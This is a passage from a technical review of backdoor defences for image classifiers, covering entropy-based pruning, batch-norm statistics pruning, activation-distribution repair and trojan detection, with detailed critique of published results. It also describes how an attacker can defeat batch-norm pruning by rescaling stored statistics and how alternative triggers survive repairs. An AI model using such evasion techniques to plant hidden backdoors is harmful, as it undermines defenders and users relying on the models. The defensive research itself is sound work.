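EP is for a defender who has the poisoned training set but does not know which images carry the trigger. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole data set, which installs the backdoor.
2. Pass the training images through it and record every neuron's pre-activations.
3. Standardise each neuron's pre-activations to mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Estimate each neuron's differential entropy.
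5. In each layer, compute the mean and standard deviation of these entropies, and set to zero the weights of every neuron that lies more than u standard deviations below the mean.

The authors set u to 3 for CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes, and to 4 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images in 200 classes. They do not say which estimator they used in the fourth step, but sampling error is small with a single variable and tens of thousands of images. For 45,000 independent Gaussian values, the standard error of an average log density is about 0.003 nats, far below the 0.097 nats that separate the example neuron from a Gaussian even at ρ = 0.01.

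The threshold also limits how much of a layer EP can remove. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1+u²) of any set of numbers can lie u or more standard deviations below its mean. EP can therefore remove at most 10% of a layer with u = 3, and 5.9% with u = 4. These limits are high enough for a backdoor that relies on a handful of neurons, but EP would leave part of one that had spread across a fifth of a layer.

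Low entropy is also not specific to triggers. In CIFAR-10 a tenth of the original images show trucks, so a neuron that responds only to trucks could have nearly the same 90-to-10 mixture as the example above, and EP would be just as likely to remove it. The paper compares entropy with its direct measure of a neuron's role in the backdoor and finds that entropy picks out the most important neurons, along with some false positives.

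### Pruning by batch-normalisation statistics

BNP is for a defender who receives a finished model and has only clean images. It relies on batch normalisation, which many image networks apply to each channel. During training, batch normalisation subtracts the mean of the current batch and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. The network also stores running averages of the means and variances, which it uses on new inputs after training.

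If the training data were poisoned, the stored averages describe clean and triggered images together. Zheng and colleagues compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel on clean images and compare them with the stored values, μ̃ and σ̃. Treating both distributions as Gaussian gives a closed formula:

D(clean‖stored) = ln(σ̃/σ) + [σ² + (μ−μ̃)²] / (2σ̃²) − ½.

For the example neuron at ρ = 0.1, the clean mean is 0 and the clean variance is 1, while the stored mean is 0.6 and the stored variance is 4.24. The divergence is 0.722 + 0.160 − 0.5 = 0.383 nats. A benign neuron has a divergence close to zero. BNP removes every neuron whose divergence is more than u standard deviations above its layer's average.

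A truck detector would usually pass this test, since trucks are about as common in a representative clean sample as they were in training. But the divergence shrinks faster than the entropy shortfall as poisoned images become rarer. At ρ = 0.01 the divergence is 0.022 nats, about a seventeenth of its value at ρ = 0.1, while the entropy shortfall is about a quarter of its value at ρ = 0.1.

Small triggers also weaken the signal. Batch normalisation averages over all positions in the grid, while EP keeps only the largest value. If a patch raises the value at only one of 16 positions, then at ρ = 0.1 0.6% of the values shift, and the divergence falls from 0.383 to 0.010. The authors' plots for one late layer are consistent with this, with divergences on a scale of about 0.002 for the BadNets patch and 0.8 for Blend, which covers the whole image. BNP can still find the BadNets neurons because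 its threshold is relative to the layer.

An attacker who supplies the model can defeat BNP without altering the backdoor at all. Batch normalisation computes γ̃(x−μ̃)/σ̃ + β̃, where γ̃ and β̃ are the learned scale and shift. The attacker replaces the stored values with μ and σ from clean data, and then sets

γ = γ̃σ/σ̃ and β = β̃ + γ̃(μ−μ̃)/σ̃.

The network's output is unchanged for every input, but the divergence is now zero. The authors acknowledge this evasion. It does not work against EP, because EP measures the activations directly.

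### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

The main experiments used ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 10%. Besides the attacks already introduced, they included Refool, whose triggers imitate reflections in glass, and input-aware and SSBA, which both fit a different trigger to each image. They used BadNets in its usual all-to-one form and in an all-to-all form, which assigns each triggered image to the class after its own. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

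| Attack | CIFAR-10: before | EP | BNP | Tiny-ImageNet: before | EP | BNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 100.00 | 0.86 | 1.60 | 97.38 | 0.86 | 1.60 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.89 | 0.61 | 0.72 | – | – | – |
| Label-consistent | 98.83 | 0.91 | 7.03 | 56.58 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| WaNet | 99.67 | 2.80 | 3.39 | 99.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Blend | 99.62 | 2.24 | 2.71 | 99.83 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
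| Refool | 98.40 | 8.90 | 6.48 | 80.61 | 17.07 | 23.79 |
| Input-aware | 97.91 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 98.28 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SSBA | – | – | – | 99.78 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

For all-to-one BadNets on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 93.86% before EP and 93.88% after. Neither method lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 or 2.4 points on Tiny-ImageNet. These results are strong, especially because neither method retrains the network.

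But the text of the paper overstates these results. It says that both methods reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 to below 1%, but eight of the fourteen values in its table are higher, including 8.90% and 6.48% for Refool. On Tiny-ImageNet, Refool's success rate was still 17% and 24%, while a rival method, adversarial neuron pruning, reduced it to 0.21% with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. The BadNets values after pruning are also identical to two decimal places on the two data sets, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

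Zheng and colleagues suggest that Refool is harder because its clean and triggered distributions are closer together. In the two-Gaussian example, halving the distance between the means from 6 to 3, at ρ = 0.1, cuts the entropy shortfall from 0.399 to 0.061 and the KL divergence from 0.383 to 0.098. The entropy signal weakens more, which agrees with a further test in which Zheng and colleagues gradually loosened the thresholds until attack success fell below 10%. Removing two or three neurons was enough for BadNets and Blend with either method, but for Refool BNP had to remove 6 neurons and EP 79.

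The number of clean images had surprisingly little effect on BNP. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 10 to 500 clean images, 10 were enough against BadNets, the label-consistent attack and Blend. Larger samples made the results steadier but did not improve the average, except against Refool, where BNP clearly needed more images. Each image contributes a whole grid of values to the mean and variance, so even ten images provide many values.

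They also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments at lower poisoning rates. At 1%, EP still reduced BadNets to 0.91%, but Refool remained at 24% with EP and 21% with BNP. The trend is not smooth, since the Refool figures at 5% were 4.5% and 2.1%, lower than at 10%. The label-consistent attack remained at 16% and 12% at the 5% rate. Without repeated runs or error bars, it is hard to tell how much of this variation comes from the poisoning rate and how much from the particular networks.

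Finally, they tried two attacks that train the network to keep clean and triggered representations close together. Attack success was 3% and 25% after EP, and 36% and 37% after BNP. An attacker who controls training can therefore weaken the pattern but not easily remove it.

### Does the pattern hold for every attack?

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which runs many attacks and defences under one protocol, provides the most direct independent test of EP and BNP. Both performed unevenly across attacks. Wu and colleagues infer that the activation distributions may vary considerably with the trigger and the poisoning rate, which is hard to reconcile with a pattern that stays the same across attacks.

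They also disagree with the original paper about the threshold. Zheng and colleagues presented the wide range of workable values for u as an advantage, but in the benchmark's tests with BadNets and Blend at 5% poisoning, EP's threshold strongly affected both attack success and clean accuracy. The benchmark also notes that both methods use batch-normalisation layers. EP's definition does not strictly require them, but BNP needs their stored statistics and so cannot run on standard vision transformers, which have none.

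*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) bears on the two methods' assumption that backdoor neurons are separable, though it tested other pruning defences. It ranked neurons by their trigger-activated change, and pruning the highest-ranked ones mitigated all ten of its baseline attacks. So separable backdoor neurons are common, but the paper also introduced an attack, Grond, that resisted defences aimed at such neurons. Separability seems to depend on whether the attack was designed to avoid it.

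Another objection concerns attacks with several target classes. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) argues that the network must then recognise an image's original class before it can choose the wrong label, so it processes triggered images much like clean ones and pruning has no separate neurons to remove. The paper makes this argument about fine-pruning, and the 2022 results suggest that it does not apply to EP. Against all-to-all BadNets on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning left attack success at 66.82%, while EP reduced it to 0.61%. A network can apparently process the original class in shared neurons and still detect the trigger in a few separate ones.

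*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a harder case, a backdoor in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by discrete pulses. The attacker leaves all labels correct, and the network learns the trigger with neurons that it also uses for clean inputs. Pruning the neurons that fired least on clean data, up to a loss of 4 points in clean accuracy, did not reliably reduce attack success. EP might still detect such a neuron, because it selects neurons whose values form two separate groups rather than neurons that are inactive. But removing the neuron would also remove its normal function, no matter how accurate the measure is.

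Very low poisoning rates make pruning harder in general. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023), with BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, adversarial neuron pruning reduced clean accuracy to 14.42%, and the paper's own method reduced it to 56.32% before fine-tuning. The example neuron suggests that BNP has the same difficulty, since its divergence at that rate is only 0.0001 nats.

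The small accuracy losses from EP and BNP also need a control, because both methods remove outliers, and a network without a backdoor has outliers too. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that papers commonly report too little about behaviour under benign conditions. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran this control for eight other defences by applying each to a nearly identical network trained with almost no poisoned images. Seven defences lowered that network's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth destroyed the network.

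Xu and colleagues also found that BackdoorBench had trained its WaNet and input-aware networks with a learning rate that never decayed. These networks started with unusually low accuracy, so fine-tuning appeared to improve them. The 2022 experiments used a decaying rate and should not have this fault, but they included no unpoisoned network. Running EP and BNP on an unpoisoned network would show how many neurons they remove when there is no backdoor.

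## The distance between clean and triggered activations

Entropy-based pruning and BNP are ways to look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Anyone who has the trigger can measure its effect directly by passing the same images through the network with and without it and computing a distance between the two sets of activations. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) did this for six triggers in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*. They also tested a network without a backdoor, a control missing from the pruning study. The average KL divergence in the last hidden layer was below 0.01 nats in that network, compared with 0.27 to 0.87 nats in backdoored networks.

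### What each measure guarantees

Suppose that an observer sees one activation, which is equally likely to come from a clean or a triggered input, and has to guess which. The best rule is to pick the distribution with the higher density at the observed value. Since max(p, q) = ½(p + q + |p − q|), this rule is right with probability

½ ∫ max(p, q) = (1 + TV)/2.

For the on-off neuron that is active on 50% of triggered and 10% of clean inputs, the TV distance is 0.4, so a detector that uses only this neuron can be right at most 70% of the time.

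The formula assumes equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs. If only 10% are triggered, an active neuron still comes more often from a clean input (9% of all inputs are clean and activate it, compared with 5% that are triggered and do so), and the best guess is "clean" whether or not the neuron is active. For any mix of inputs, a detector's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate cannot exceed TV.

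KL divergence puts an upper limit on how well a trigger can be detected, through Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), with KL in nats. The inequality holds for both directions of the divergence, so the smaller value gives the tighter bound. For the example neuron, 0.368 nats gives TV ≤ 0.429. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees that a trigger is hard to detect, but a trigger can also be hard to detect when the divergence is large. If a neuron is never active on clean inputs and is active on 1% of triggered ones, D(triggered‖clean) is infinite, yet the best guess at whether an input is triggered is right only 50.5% of the time.

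The JS divergence bounds TV from both sides:

JS/ln 2 ≤ TV ≤ √(2 JS).

The lower bound is the inequality of Melbourne and colleagues with equal groups, and the upper bound comes from applying Pinsker's inequality to each distribution paired with the average of the two. For the example neuron, these bounds put TV between 0.147 and 0.451.

Clean and triggered activations can have equal entropy and still be easy to tell apart, because entropy depends on how concentrated a distribution is and not on where it lies. The normal distributions N(0,1) and N(10,1) both have an entropy of 1.419 nats, but the best guess at which one a sample came from is wrong only about three times in ten million. Similarly, a neuron active on 10% of clean inputs and 90% of triggered ones has the same entropy on both, with a TV distance of 0.8. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* that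 their backdoor goes undetected until it activates, and a small entropy gap could not establish this.

### Six triggers in clean and backdoored networks

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all-to-one attacks, using five networks per trigger. The triggers were WaNet, a 3 × 3 patch, a faint chessboard pattern, a single altered pixel, and two invisible patterns, one with a limit on the number of altered pixels (L0) and the other with a limit on the overall size of the change (L2). For most triggers, they poisoned 100 images from each of the nine non-target classes, a poisoning rate ρ of about 1.8%. WaNet needed 900 per class, or about 16%.

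They estimate each neuron separately: they divide its range of activations into intervals of width 0.1, compute the share of clean and of triggered images in each interval, and apply the discrete formulas to these shares. Merging values into intervals can hide a difference. Sampling error tends to push the estimate up, so even an ineffective trigger should give a value slightly above zero.

The table shows the clean, backdoored and repaired networks, in that order. The repair method is the paper's own. The values appear to be averages over the layer's 512 neurons.

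| Trigger | KL, in nats | JS, as published | TV, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.0022 / 0.3211 / 0.0291 | 0.0239 / 0.2867 / 0.0952 | 634 / 8,877 / 2,464 |
| Chessboard | 0.0010 / 0.7520 / 0.0141 | 0.0166 / 0.3528 / 0.0583 | 376 / 11,177 / 1,705 |
| Invisible, L0 | 0.0013 / 0.4029 / 0.0337 | 0.0185 / 0.3275 / 0.0847 | 462 / 9,204 / 2,490 |
| Invisible, L2 | 0.0085 / 0.8730 / 0.0402 | 0.0461 / 0.3898 / 0.0986 | 1,240 / 12,482 / 2,795 |
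| Single pixel | 0.0017 / 0.4385 / 0.0146 | 0.0214 / 0.3041 / 0.0582 | 554 / 10,119 / 1,761 |
| WaNet | 0.0037 / 0.2708 / 0.0389 | 0.0311 / 0.2215 / 0.0611 | 806 / 7,238 / 1,749 |

The published TV distances exceed 1, the maximum possible, so they are on some other scale, probably raw differences between histogram counts. Only their ratios are usable, and the values for the backdoored networks are 9 to 30 times the clean level.

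The JS column almost certainly gives the square root of the JS divergence. When two distributions are nearly equal, their JS divergence is about a quarter of their KL divergence. For the clean networks, the published values are 5 to 17 times the KL divergence, but their squares are 25% to 28% of it.

On this reading, the bound TV ≤ √(2 JS) limits the average neuron's TV distance for the patch to 0.034 in the clean network and 0.41 in the backdoored one. The best guess from an average neuron about whether an input contains the patch would then be right at most 52% of the time in the clean network and 70% in the backdoored one.

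The control is convincing because the backdoored value is far higher for every trigger and measure, and because each distance compares activations within one network, so it needs no common coordinate system between networks. One small weakness is that the interval width is fixed, so networks with larger activations are divided more finely than networks with smaller ones.

### One neuron and the whole layer

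The layer as a whole separates the two groups much better than the average neuron, whose success rate is 70%. In the patch experiment, the backdoored networks assigned 95.7% of triggered images to the target class, using only the activations of this layer. They misclassified 8.8% of clean images. Even if all these errors had gone to the target class, the networks would have put at most 9.8% of clean images from the other nine classes there. The probability of being assigned to the target class is therefore at least 0.86 higher for triggered images than for these clean images, so the TV distance for the whole layer is at least 0.86.

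Small differences add up across neurons. Suppose that a trigger moves each of 512 independent neurons from N(0,1) to N(0.2,1). Guessing from one neuron whether an input contains the trigger is right 54% of the time, while the best guess from all 512 is right 98.8% of the time. Clean and triggered activations can even have the same distribution in each neuron and differ only in how the neurons vary together. So a small average distance per neuron is not evidence that a trigger is hard to detect, although a small distance for the whole layer is.

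### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Li and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that closing the gap between the distributions restores the correct classification. The model has two equally common classes, −1 and +1, whose inputs are normally distributed around −μ and μ with variance σ² in every direction. The trigger shifts inputs of class −1 by a vector ε and may change their variance to σ_b². The attacker wants these inputs classified as +1. The network has one hidden layer with batch normalisation and no non-linear function. It classifies more than half of each class correctly, and the attack succeeds more than half the time.

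The correction changes only the means and standard deviations that batch normalisation uses. With the right values, triggered inputs have exactly the same hidden distribution as clean inputs of class −1. A parameter α interpolates between this full correction (α = 0) and the original network (α = 1). Theorem 3.1 states that the probability that the network assigns a triggered input to its original class falls steadily as α rises.

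In outline, the proof uses the score for class −1 minus the score for class +1. This difference is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is normal too. It is positive with probability Φ(r), where r is its mean divided by its standard deviation and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. The ratio r is positive under full correction, because the network classifies most clean inputs of class −1 correctly, and negative without correction, because the attack usually succeeds. Since r is linear in α, it decreases steadily from full correction to no correction.

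For instance, if r falls from 1.5 to −2, the network gives the original class to 2% of triggered inputs without correction, 40% with half the correction, 73% with three quarters of it, and 93% with all of it.

The theorem also assumes that σ_b is no larger than σ, but the linearity of r makes this condition unnecessary. The paper's formula for the corrected variance omits the square from the factor (σ_b/σ)². The proof uses the right value, so this looks like a misprint.

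A more important limit is that the theorem applies to a single network and a single trigger as the correction gets weaker. It does not imply that a trigger with a larger distance than another makes a stronger attack, and in the experiments the larger distance often belonged to the weaker attack. The L0 pattern had the highest attack success rate, 99.9%, with a KL divergence of 0.40 nats, while the chessboard reached 96.9% with 0.75 nats.

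### Correcting the activations

In a real network the defender does not know the trigger, and the activations are not normally distributed. The method deals with this as follows:

1. For every ordered pair of classes, a detector searches for the smallest change that moves images of one class into the other. An unusually small change indicates a backdoor and serves as an estimate of its trigger.
2. The defender adds the estimated trigger to clean images.
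3. A simple function shifts, rescales and clips each neuron's activation z: h(z) = max{min{(z − μ)/σ, ω}, v}. In layers with batch normalisation, the stored mean and standard deviation take the place of μ and σ.
4. Gradient descent chooses the parameters that minimise the summed distance, over all neurons and layers, between triggered activations in the corrected copy and clean activations in the original network.
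5. A new image goes through the original network first. If the result is the suspected target class, the image also goes through the corrected copy. If the two disagree, the method treats the image as triggered and uses the copy's answer.

For ResNet-18, this adjusts fewer than 10,000 numbers and leaves about 11 million trained weights alone. The defender had 100 clean images per class. The results are in per cent, with the values before and after the repair:

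| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Original class recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 91.22 / 90.32 | 95.73 / 1.39 | 3.97 / 88.35 |
| Chessboard | 91.35 / 90.72 | 96.85 / 1.27 | 2.93 / 87.87 |
| Invisible, L0 | 91.35 / 90.68 | 99.89 / 0.33 | 0.10 / 89.24 |
| Invisible, L2 | 91.30 / 90.05 | 98.89 / 0.42 | 1.07 / 83.83 |
| Single pixel | 91.38 / 90.58 | 89.12 / 1.04 | 10.16 / 88.63 |
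| WaNet | 90.32 / 89.45 | 91.53 / 0.41 | 7.72 / 85.30 |

The repair works on these attacks, although the KL divergence afterwards was still about 5 to 26 times that of a clean network. The choice of which distance to minimise made almost no difference. Repairing the chessboard networks with TV, JS or KL left distances that agreed to within about 3%.

A smaller distance is not always better. Neural Cleanse, an earlier defence, fine-tunes all the weights on images that contain the estimated trigger but are labelled correctly. It left a smaller distance than the new method for four of the six triggers, yet it recovered the original class less often for all six. Fine-tuning on so few images had lowered clean accuracy to between 87% and 89%, so the triggered activations closely matched clean activations that had become less useful. A network that gave every image the same activations would have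 a distance of zero but could not distinguish between classes.

Many images may not return to their original class even when the attack success rate is low after the correction. With a trigger of faint wavy stripes over the whole image, the correction reduced attack success from 99.9% to 1.6%, but only 34% of the images returned to their original class. For Blend, attack success was 12.8% after the correction, and 63% of the images returned to their original class.

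The method caught at least 98.7% of the triggered images for each of the six triggers, but it also flagged 11% to 20% of the clean images in the target class. STRIP, which blends each image with clean ones and measures the entropy of the predicted classes, caught only 2% of WaNet images at a 15% false-positive rate.

The method changes a network only if its first step, detection, finds a backdoor, which protects clean networks from damage. Adversarial neuron pruning, which has no such check, lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned network by 18.8 points. The detector's standard threshold of 7 missed some class pairs in the WaNet attacks, so it was lowered to 3 for them.

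### Does the last hidden layer show the trigger best?

The published distances come from the last hidden layer. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li argued in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)* (2024) that this layer is not always the best one for separating clean from triggered images. They tested six attacks on two network types, with CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. In each layer, they averaged the activations of clean images of the target class, then measured the angle between this average and the activations of other images. The gap between clean and triggered images was usually largest in a layer in the second half of the network. In one traffic-sign network with a BadNets trigger, the gap had nearly vanished by the last layer before the classifier.

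This is consistent with the distances Li and colleagues report, because the two papers compare triggered images with different clean ones. Jebreel and colleagues use clean images *of the target class*. The network gives these the same label as the triggered images, so the activations of the two groups can converge towards the end of the network. Li and colleagues use the same images without the trigger, which get a different label from the triggered versions, so the activations have to differ in the last hidden layer.

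Processing cannot increase the TV distance between two distributions or add information about the trigger. Measured exactly over whole layers, the distance is therefore largest at the input and cannot grow with depth. If a simple measure, such as an angle or an average over neurons, peaks in the middle of the network, the difference has become easier to detect with that measure, but the layer does not contain more information about the trigger than earlier layers.

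Jebreel and colleagues' detector finds the layer where clean target-class images move furthest toward their average in a single step. It then adds up an image's similarity to the clean average over that layer and the two before it. It detected 98.1% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 with 1.3% false positives, and all of them on the traffic signs with 5.9% false positives. Activation clustering, an older method that uses the last hidden layer, detected 97% on CIFAR-10 but only 25% on the traffic signs.

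Repair can still rely on the last hidden layer. There Iwahana and colleagues estimate the trigger's shift from clean images alone. For each class k, they look for the shortest vector s that would move every clean representation zᵢ into that class:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(zᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j,

where w_k holds the final layer's weights for class k. Backdoor training moves the boundary of the target class closer to the clean data, so the vector for that class should be unusually short. On CIFAR-10, its length was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average over classes, depending on the attack. In a clean network, the shortest vector was only 1.48 below.

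Fine-tuning each network to classify the shifted representations correctly then reduced average attack success over six attacks from 99.7% to 2.4%, although the BadNets trigger still worked on 10.9% of images. Unlike TV, the length of s ignores how widely the activations spread, so it gives no bound on detection, but it can be computed without any triggered images.

### What a distance for one trigger leaves out

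The distance between clean and triggered activations describes only the trigger used to measure it. It contains no information about other changes to an image that might produce the same response. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They took the difference between the average triggered and the average clean activation as the backdoor's direction. In one BadNets network, they moved the activations of clean images along this direction without changing the images. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance, and to nearly 100% after the full distance. The activations do not have to match those of the original trigger exactly, so other inputs might have the same effect.

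They then optimised small pixel changes, separately for each image, to produce both the target class and a shift in this direction. These alternative triggers survived repairs that had nearly disabled the original one:

| Repair, CIFAR-10 | Original trigger | Alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 8–21% | 74–87% |
| Neural attention distillation | 7–10% | 63–85% |

The ranges cover the different attacks. BAN fine-tunes the network while perturbing its neurons, and neural attention distillation fine-tunes the network to match a clean teacher network.

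A defender who measured only the original trigger's success, or only the distance it causes, would probably consider these networks repaired. It is less clear whether the backdoor causes the remaining weakness. Ordinary networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with optimised pixel changes, and the changes used here could be as large as 32/255 per pixel. At that size, a standard adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor direction succeeded on 94% to 100% of images in the unrepaired CIFAR-10 networks, about as often as the guided attack. Abad and colleagues confirmed that the original triggers do nothing in clean networks, but they did not run the optimised attack on those networks in the main experiments. If it succeeded there as often, the alternative triggers would be evidence of general fragility rather than a surviving backdoor.

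The repair by Li and colleagues may be somewhat less exposed, because its correction is fitted only to an estimated trigger and still works on the real one. But the estimate is designed to resemble the real trigger, and a pattern optimised against the corrected copy would be a much harder test.

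## How unevenly a layer's states are used

Measuring the distance between clean and triggered activations requires the trigger or a good estimate of it. Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski (2021), in *Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks Using Interactive Simulations*, tried to detect backdoors from clean data instead. They counted how often each combination of active and inactive units occurred in each layer, and compared the counts between a backdoored network and a clean one. They expected a backdoor to occupy extra combinations, so that a backdoored network would spread its activity more evenly across them. Their results partly fit this, but the reported differences may largely reflect misclassified test points.

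### Counting a layer's states

For each input, a unit counts as 1 if its output is positive and as 0 otherwise. The resulting string of bits is the layer's state. If only the second of four units is active, for example, the state is 0100. A layer of m units has K = 2^m possible states, so a layer of eight units has 256.

The simulator passes every data point through the network and builds a histogram of states for each layer and predicted class. Dividing the counts by the size of the class gives a distribution Q = (q₁, …, q_K). A layer may have too few units or be poorly trained if several classes share a state, and it may have more units than it needs if one class occupies many states. In one simulated network where a class occupied several states of a layer, deleting two of that layer's units did not lower accuracy.

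The entropy of these states does not depend on the scale of the activations, so it avoids a weakness of the autoencoder entropies of Chacón and Najafirad. Multiplying a unit's output by a positive number leaves its bit unchanged, and reordering the units only renames the states. But the states don't show how strongly a unit responds, so a trigger that makes an active unit ten times more active leaves the state the same.

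### Divergence from uniform use is an entropy deficit

If a layer used all its states equally often, each would have probability 1/K. The KL divergence of Q from this uniform distribution U is

D(Q‖U) = Σ qᵢ log₂(K qᵢ) = log₂ K + Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ = log₂ K − H(Q).

The divergence is how far the layer's entropy falls below log₂ K, the highest entropy that K states can have. Bajcsy and colleagues call this divergence inefficiency and measure it in bits.

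Their actual reference reserves K/C states for each of C classes and gives each reserved state a probability of C/K. The exact divergence would require deciding which states belong to which class, and it would be infinite whenever a class used a state outside its share. The modified version avoids this by assigning C/K to every state that occurs:

D̂ = Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ − log₂(C/K) = log₂ K − H(Q) − log₂ C.

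So the modification only subtracts log₂ C, which is one bit for two classes. The result is no longer a true divergence and can be negative when a class uses more states than the reference reserves for it. The journal text misprints this condition, but *Scientific Calculator for Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski, 2020) states it correctly.

A layer with two units has four states. Suppose the inputs of one class divide equally between 00 and 01, and 10% of them then receive the trigger. The table shows what happens if the triggered inputs all move to the unused state 11, and what happens if they all move to 00 instead.

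| Inputs | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Entropy, bits | D(Q‖U) | D̂, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 10% triggered, in state 11 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.369 | 0.631 | −0.369 |
| 10% triggered, in state 00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.993 | 1.007 | 0.007 |

The backdoor raises the entropy only if it uses a new or rare state. If it reuses a common one, the entropy falls slightly.

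### Backdoors in patterns of dots

The simulated data are blue and orange dots in a plane, arranged as a circle, a spiral, two clusters, or four squares with alternating colours (the exclusive-or pattern). A backdoor, called a "trojan" in the study, was planted by choosing an area within one colour's region and giving its dots the other colour, so the trigger is a location. Nine designs, T1 to T9, varied the size, shape, position and number of these areas.

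The main network had six hidden layers of eight units. Detection works as follows:

1. Train one network on the original dots and another on the altered ones, until both are close to 100% accurate on their training data.
2. Pass unaltered dots through both networks and compute D̂ for each layer and class.
3. Subtract the backdoored network's value from the clean network's. The result is Δ(P) for the blue class and Δ(N) for the orange one.
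4. Compare these differences with a threshold σ, set from the variation between repeated runs.

The constants cancel in the subtraction, so Δ should equal the entropy in the backdoored network minus the entropy in the clean one. If Δ(P) is above σ and Δ(N) is below −σ, this indicates that the trigger turns blue into orange. If Δ(P) is below −σ and Δ(N) is above σ, it suggests that the trigger turns orange into blue. Two values above σ indicate triggers in both classes. If both values are between −σ and σ, the backdoor is undetectable.

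This measure is preferable to the JS divergence because units in separately trained networks do not correspond, so comparing the two histograms state by state would be meaningless. Bajcsy and colleagues preferred it because the JS divergence needs a pair of networks, but their detector needs a pair too.

Most of the published results are differences, measured in bits. The bounds for T1 and T2 cover both backdoors. Bajcsy and colleagues give the T6 and T7 results in an appendix.

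| Backdoor | Data and altered dots | Δ(P) | Δ(N) | Inferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, T2 | Circle, orange disc inside the blue one | above 0.454 | below −0.702 | Blue to orange |
| T8 | Spiral, four orange stretches | above 0.48 | below −0.769 | Blue to orange |
| T9 | Spiral, four stretches in each class | above −0.034 | above 0.035 | Probably both |
| T6 | Exclusive-or, two squares | positive | positive, except −0.047 in the last layer | Both |
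| T7 | Two clusters, one disc in each | positive, except −0.284 in the last layer | positive | Both |

The verdict on T6 may be wrong. The study's own list of designs describes both squares as orange, which would put both in the blue class.

### Misclassified dots in the clean data

The differences do not seem to be simply changes in entropy, judging by the output layer. This layer has a single unit and therefore two states, one for each class. A clean network that classifies the orange dots correctly puts nearly all of them in one state, so their entropy is close to zero. Entropy cannot be negative, so if Δ(N) were simply the change in entropy, it could not be far below zero in this layer. But the published values for T1 and T2 are all below −0.702, apparently with the output layer included.

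The likely cause is that the histograms are for predicted classes, but the formula divides their counts by the number of dots *labelled* with each class. In the unaltered data, the trigger's area is full of blue dots, which the backdoored network classifies as orange. Suppose that this happens to 41% of all blue dots and that the classes are equally large. The orange output state then has a "probability" of 1.41 and the blue one 0.59. Since 1.41 log₂ 1.41 = 0.699 and 0.59 log₂ 0.59 = −0.449, the formula gives Δ(N) = −0.699 and Δ(P) = 0.449, within 0.005 of the published bounds.

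The same calculation fits the spirals. For T8, a share of 45% gives Δ(P) = −0.777 and Δ(N) = 0.474. In T9 the errors in the two classes nearly cancel, and a net shift of 2.4% towards blue gives Δ(P) = −0.035 and Δ(N) = 0.034. T8 used the same spiral as T9 and had large values, which counts against Bajcsy and colleagues' explanation that T9's values are small because the spiral is complex.

This explanation is reconstructed from published numbers, and only the simulator's code could confirm it. If it is right, the smallest differences in the table measure how many clean dots the backdoored network misclassifies, and an ordinary accuracy test would find the backdoor just as easily. The authors concede that accuracy on clean data may fall below 100% in the simulations, but expect the loss to be negligible in practice. In an image classifier, this part of the signal would disappear along with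 the loss of accuracy, because clean images do not normally contain the trigger.

### Checks on data, architecture and backdoor type

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the stability of D̂ by generating new dots from the same distribution, which gave a standard deviation of about 0.1 bits. Retraining from different starting weights gave a standard deviation of up to about 0.46 bits. If two networks vary independently by that much, the difference between their D̂ values has a standard deviation of 0.65 bits. The lowest values of Δ(P) for T1, T2 and T8 are smaller than this, so retraining alone could produce them. The signs agreed across layers, but the layers of one network do not vary independently.

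Adding noise to the dots lowered D̂ for both classes in every layer. D̂ was intended to behave this way, but it also means that a network trained on noisier data could look backdoored.

Adding units to a layer raised D̂ in that layer. The formula nearly guarantees this, because a new unit doubles K, adding one bit to log₂ K, while the entropy can rise by at most one bit if the other units behave as before. Adding whole layers had no consistent effect. Average D̂ was 1.48, 1.67, 1.86, 1.68 and 2.05 bits in networks with one to five layers of four units, and the authors concluded that D̂ cannot be used to compare different architectures. Retraining these small networks changed D̂ by less than 0.1 bits, compared with 0.364 bits for a larger network on the same circle data, so the background variation may grow with network size.

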